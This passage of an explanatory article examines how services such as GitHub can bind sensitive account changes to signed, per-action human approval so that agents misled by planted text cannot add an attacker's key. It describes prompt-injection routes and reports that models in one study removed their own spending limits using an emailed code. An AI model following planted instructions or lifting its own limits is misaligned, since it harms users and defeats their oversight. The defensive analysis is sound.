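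South also describes a proposed extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The extension lets a tool's server send the user to a trusted web address for a sensitive step, so that passwords and payment details don't pass through the agent's program. This helps only if the user opens the address somewhere the agent can't reach. If the user and agent share a browser, the page would open in a tab the agent may be able to operate.

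Registering a new approval phone has to require approval on the old one. Otherwise, software could register its own device and use it to approve every later request. Some protected actions only reveal information. If the developer approves a request to view recovery codes and GitHub displays them in the agent's tab, the agent can read them. GitHub could display them on the phone instead.

### A signature over the details

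If the phone returns only a "yes", the service has to keep track of which request it answered, but a signature can include that information. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires a version of this for online payments, called *dynamic linking*. The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the payer's approval produces an authentication code specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the displayed details from tampering.

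To apply the rule to an account change, the service writes a message *m* containing a one-time number, the account, the type of change and every detail that matters. The user's device displays *m* and signs it with a private key, producing a signature *s*. The service checks *s* against its own copy of *m*. If an agent submits a different change *m*′, the signature doesn't match. The service also rejects a second submission of *m* because it has already marked the one-time number as used.

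An ordinary passkey can provide the signature, because the service can derive the challenge from *m*. However, the passkey dialog normally identifies the website, not the change, so the user has to read the details in the web page. In a shared session, some agents can run code that alters that page, which makes it an unreliable place to display them. W3C's Secure Payment Confirmation solves this for payments: the browser displays the payee and amount in its own dialog and includes them in what the authenticator signs. For account changes, a phone app that displays and signs the details would do the same.

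In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as South describes it, the user's instruction to buy something becomes a signed *Intent Mandate*. Once the agent has found an item, the user approves the purchase by signing a *Cart Mandate*. A Cart Mandate that the user signs personally comes close to a human act, provided the shop accepts it only once. But for tasks the user has authorized in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase precisely meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. The user's approval is then only as exact as those conditions, which might specify a particular kettle, a shop and a $40 limit, or might say only "a birthday present for Ana" and leave almost every choice to the agent.

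### Adding a deploy key

Suppose GitHub combined a phone with a signature, and the developer told an agent, "Add the key on my desktop to the Alder project, read-only."

1. The agent fills in the form and submits it.
2. GitHub adds nothing yet. It stores the request as a pending change with a one-time number.
3. GitHub sends the details of the pending change to the developer's phone.
4. The developer reads them and approves with a fingerprint, and the phone signs them.
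5. GitHub checks the signature against the pending change, adds the key stored there and marks the number as used.

The developer has to see every field that affects who gets access to what:

| Field | What the phone shows | What a wrong value could do |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Alder, with its owner's name | Open a different project's code |
| Key | The fingerprint of the submitted key | Give access to someone else's machine |
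| Access | Read-only | Let the key's holder change the code |
| Duration | Until someone removes the key | Leave access in place after the job is done |
| Title | "desktop", marked as text from the form | Make an unknown key look familiar |

If the developer approves read-only access and the agent then resubmits the form with write access, GitHub treats the resubmission as a new pending change with its own number. The earlier signature doesn't match the new change, so the change doesn't take effect until the developer approves a second request, which shows write access. The agent can't edit the first request either, because GitHub adds the key from its own record.

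If a planted note leads the agent to submit an attacker's key in the first place, the signature doesn't help, because GitHub's record, the phone and the signature all match the attacker's key. The only remaining protection is the developer's attention. The developer can easily notice a wrong project or access level, but not a wrong key, because its fingerprint is a string of 43 letters, digits and symbols, and the attacker can copy the title "desktop".

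GitHub could make a careless approval harder by asking the developer to type the start of the key's fingerprint, reading it from the desktop where the key is. NIST's rule for login codes relies on a similar transfer between devices. Six characters would be too few because an attacker could generate keys on rented computers until one matched, which would take about 69 billion tries (64⁶, since each character has 64 possible values). Matching ten characters would take more than a billion billion tries. Typing ten characters is a nuisance, but few people add deploy keys every day.

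If the developer checks the fingerprint, the approval passes all four tests. A person gave it during the task, for that key and project, and it can't release anything else.

### What a service needs to treat agents differently

GitHub could apply this procedure to everyone without detecting agents. If it wanted to spare people the extra prompts by keeping the two-hour window for them, it would need a sign that an agent is driving the session. To let an agent make a change without another prompt when the user has already specified that change, it would also need a trusted record of what the user authorized. Hossen names both as requirements for using the server check outside the experiment.

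ChatGPT's cloud browser identifies itself to websites through Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF for agents to use cryptographic signatures. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, each request carries three extra headers. One contains the signature, another describes how it was made, and the third gives the agent's home as chatgpt.com. A website can check the signature with OpenAI's public key, which it fetches from a published address. Several companies that filter traffic for websites, including Cloudflare and Akamai, do this automatically. One of them, HUMAN, also lets a website set permissions for the agent, so it is already practical to treat the agent differently from other visitors.

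GitHub could end elevation for any session that sends a signed request and require approval on a phone for each protected action in that session. Some of those requests would come from the user. If a person takes over the cloud browser, their requests presumably carry the same signature as the agent's, so GitHub couldn't use it to tell the two apart. A user mistaken for the agent would have to respond to one extra prompt.

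South compares Web Bot Auth to a passport because it establishes which company's agent is visiting. But the signature includes no record of what the user asked for or whether the user confirmed anything, so a misled agent's request to add an attacker's key on GitHub would still have a valid signature.

An agent in the user's everyday Chrome sends ordinary browser requests, so a missing signature doesn't show that a person made the request. The service has to rely on clues such as typing and mouse movement, which are useful but uncertain. Being strict only with agents that identify themselves also gives their makers a reason to stop identifying them. GitHub can therefore safely add protection when a signature is present, but it shouldn't relax protection when one is absent.

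Before the agent opens any page, the service must receive a record of what the user authorized, because a record that the agent's model writes after reading a stranger's issue would be worthless. The record must also be as detailed as the action. Each application in Hossen's experiment could request only one set of permissions, but real applications choose which permissions to request, so Hossen adds that the record must also name the permissions.

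The check has to cover every route to the same result. If GitHub compared new deploy keys with the record but not new access tokens, an attacker could use planted text to get the agent to create a token instead. The check also has to remain in force when the agent tries again. After a rejection, the agent's summary may repeat the planted advice, so Hossen recommends that the service send its decision directly to the user.

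An organization that runs agents against its own applications can arrange all this today because it controls both. For webhooks, it could make the comparison in a proxy in front of the application, since the request contains the whole address. For agents and applications run by separate companies, South proposes access tokens that name both the user and the agent, but an agent that clicks through the website with the user's cookie doesn't present such a token.

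### Amazon v. Perplexity and the duty to identify

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is partly about whether a service can require AI agents to identify themselves. Amazon's terms do require this, and they restrict agents to the public parts of its website, according to the law firm Cooley's account of the case, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet worked in signed-in accounts without identifying itself, and that Amazon could not tell its activity from a person's.

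A district court sided with Amazon on March 9, 2026, and barred the agent from customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4, but it ruled only on the anti-hacking laws and didn't decide whether an agent must identify itself. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the decision leaves open contract claims, including breach of the terms of service. The ruling also concerned a preliminary order, not a final judgment.

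Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reported on September 21 that Amazon now relies on contract law. At that point, whether an agent must identify itself was still an open question.

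Without waiting for a court, Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on September 20, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. The block suggests that a large company can detect at least some agents that don't identify themselves, though smaller services may be unable to.

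The August ruling may discourage companies from building agents that services can easily recognize. The judges relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and Cooley warns of greater legal risk for agents that don't go through the user's computer. ChatGPT's cloud browser is one of those agents, and it signs its requests so that services can identify it. A company that wants to limit its legal risk therefore has a reason to run its agent in the user's own browser, where services have the most trouble recognizing it.

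### Websites designed for agents

A website can also give agents a login of their own. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a website where the user decides which data each agent may use. An agent gets in as follows:

1. The user asks a separate key server for a session key for the agent and gives the agent a high, medium or low level of trust.
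2. The user passes the key's ID to the agent, which collects the key from the server. The server issues it to the agent only once.
3. The website displays a random 32-digit number. The agent combines it with the key to compute a code that only a holder of the key could produce.
4. The website gets the same key from the server, computes the code itself and admits the agent if the two match.

The website can then identify which agent is controlling the session. In the researchers' example configuration, a high-trust agent's session lasts two hours and a low-trust agent's lasts five minutes. When a low-trust agent requested the user's email address and phone number, the website provided the email address but refused the phone number. A trusted agent could make a mock purchase with the user's card details.

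The design prevents the agent from inheriting the user's elevation, because nothing the user does in their own session elevates the agent's. But the user approves a trust level, not a specific purchase, so a high-trust agent has up to two hours to buy the wrong thing. Requiring phone approval for each purchase would fix that.

Kim and Kim tested their prototype on one computer with a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, running five trials per condition. Every valid login succeeded and every invalid one failed, as expected when the system only checks fixed values. They didn't test the system against planted text. An agent took more than two minutes on average to start up and retrieve its data.

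WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a website offer agents a list of tools, such as one for updating a shopping cart, so they don't have to find the right buttons. ChatGPT supports it in the desktop app's built-in browser, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The tools work in the user's signed-in session on the open page, and the user can see which tools only read information and which make changes.

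If GitHub offered a tool for adding deploy keys, the agent would have to supply the project, key and access level as separate values, which GitHub could copy into a pending change. But a tool alone does not limit elevation, because it uses the same session as the page. The agent can also ignore the tool and fill in the form, so GitHub would have to enforce the approval on its server for both the tool and the form.

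An early 2026 draft of the WebMCP specification included a function, *requestUserInteraction*, that let a tool pause and ask the user a question. The website controls when this question appears, whereas ChatGPT's own confirmations appear only if ChatGPT's software triggers them. But if the question is an ordinary dialog in the page, an agent that controls the browser may be able to answer it. The function would be much more useful for starting a passkey check or an approval on the user's phone.

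### More prompts, less automation and slow adoption

A developer who makes protected changes at 10:00, 11:30 and 13:00 enters one password under GitHub's present rule, but would answer three requests if each elevation covered only one action. People who face many requests stop reading them, and moving the requests to a phone doesn't prevent that.

When a task needs several protected changes, the service can avoid some of the extra prompts by listing the changes on one screen and taking one approval for exactly that list. South suggests limiting credentials by the number of operations instead of by time, which would let each item on the list go through once. South also suggests asking only when a request looks unusual. That would reduce prompts further, but the service would be estimating risk again, and an attacker's key may look ordinary. Most people rarely create keys and access tokens,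 so always asking for approval of these seems worth the extra prompts.

Some automated tasks involve too many actions for a person to approve one at a time. South describes an advertising agent that receives one instruction to improve a campaign and makes hundreds of changes within seconds. A person can instead approve a limit, such as a maximum budget, which the service then enforces. Raising the limit has to require approval on a separate device, because several models in Breckenridge and colleagues' tests removed their own spending limits with a code from the user's email.

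The individual changes then fail the action test, and the user must accept some mistakes within the limit. An agent that needs a new key at 3:00 a.m. will also have to wait until its user wakes up. For a nightly job, the developer can create a narrow credential in advance, which makes the setup the human act. But a job that must create a different key each night would lose much of its value.

Services may be slow to adopt these measures. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, observes that websites adopt even established security mechanisms slowly and incompletely, and therefore proposes a defense that works without their participation. The system, INTACT, passes a page to the model one element at a time, so that text in one element can't direct the agent to act on another. It asks for the user's consent only before acting on third-party content, because asking at every step would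 defeat the purpose of an agent. In tests on 1,091 real web pages, 12.8% of attacks got through INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. The attacks that got through INTACT's planner could only trigger a request for the user's consent.

This is a good result for a defense that works on existing websites, but the defense wouldn't replace a check at GitHub. It trusts whatever a site's own server delivers, which on GitHub would include an issue written by a stranger. It does not cover attacks that span several pages, such as one that leads from an issue to the key settings. It also protects only people whose agent uses it.

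A service can require approval for each action without the cooperation of other services or agent makers. European banks already link each approval to an exact payment, whatever software the customer uses. If GitHub alone did the same for keys and tokens, it would protect GitHub accounts from misled agents in every browser, including agents that never identify themselves.
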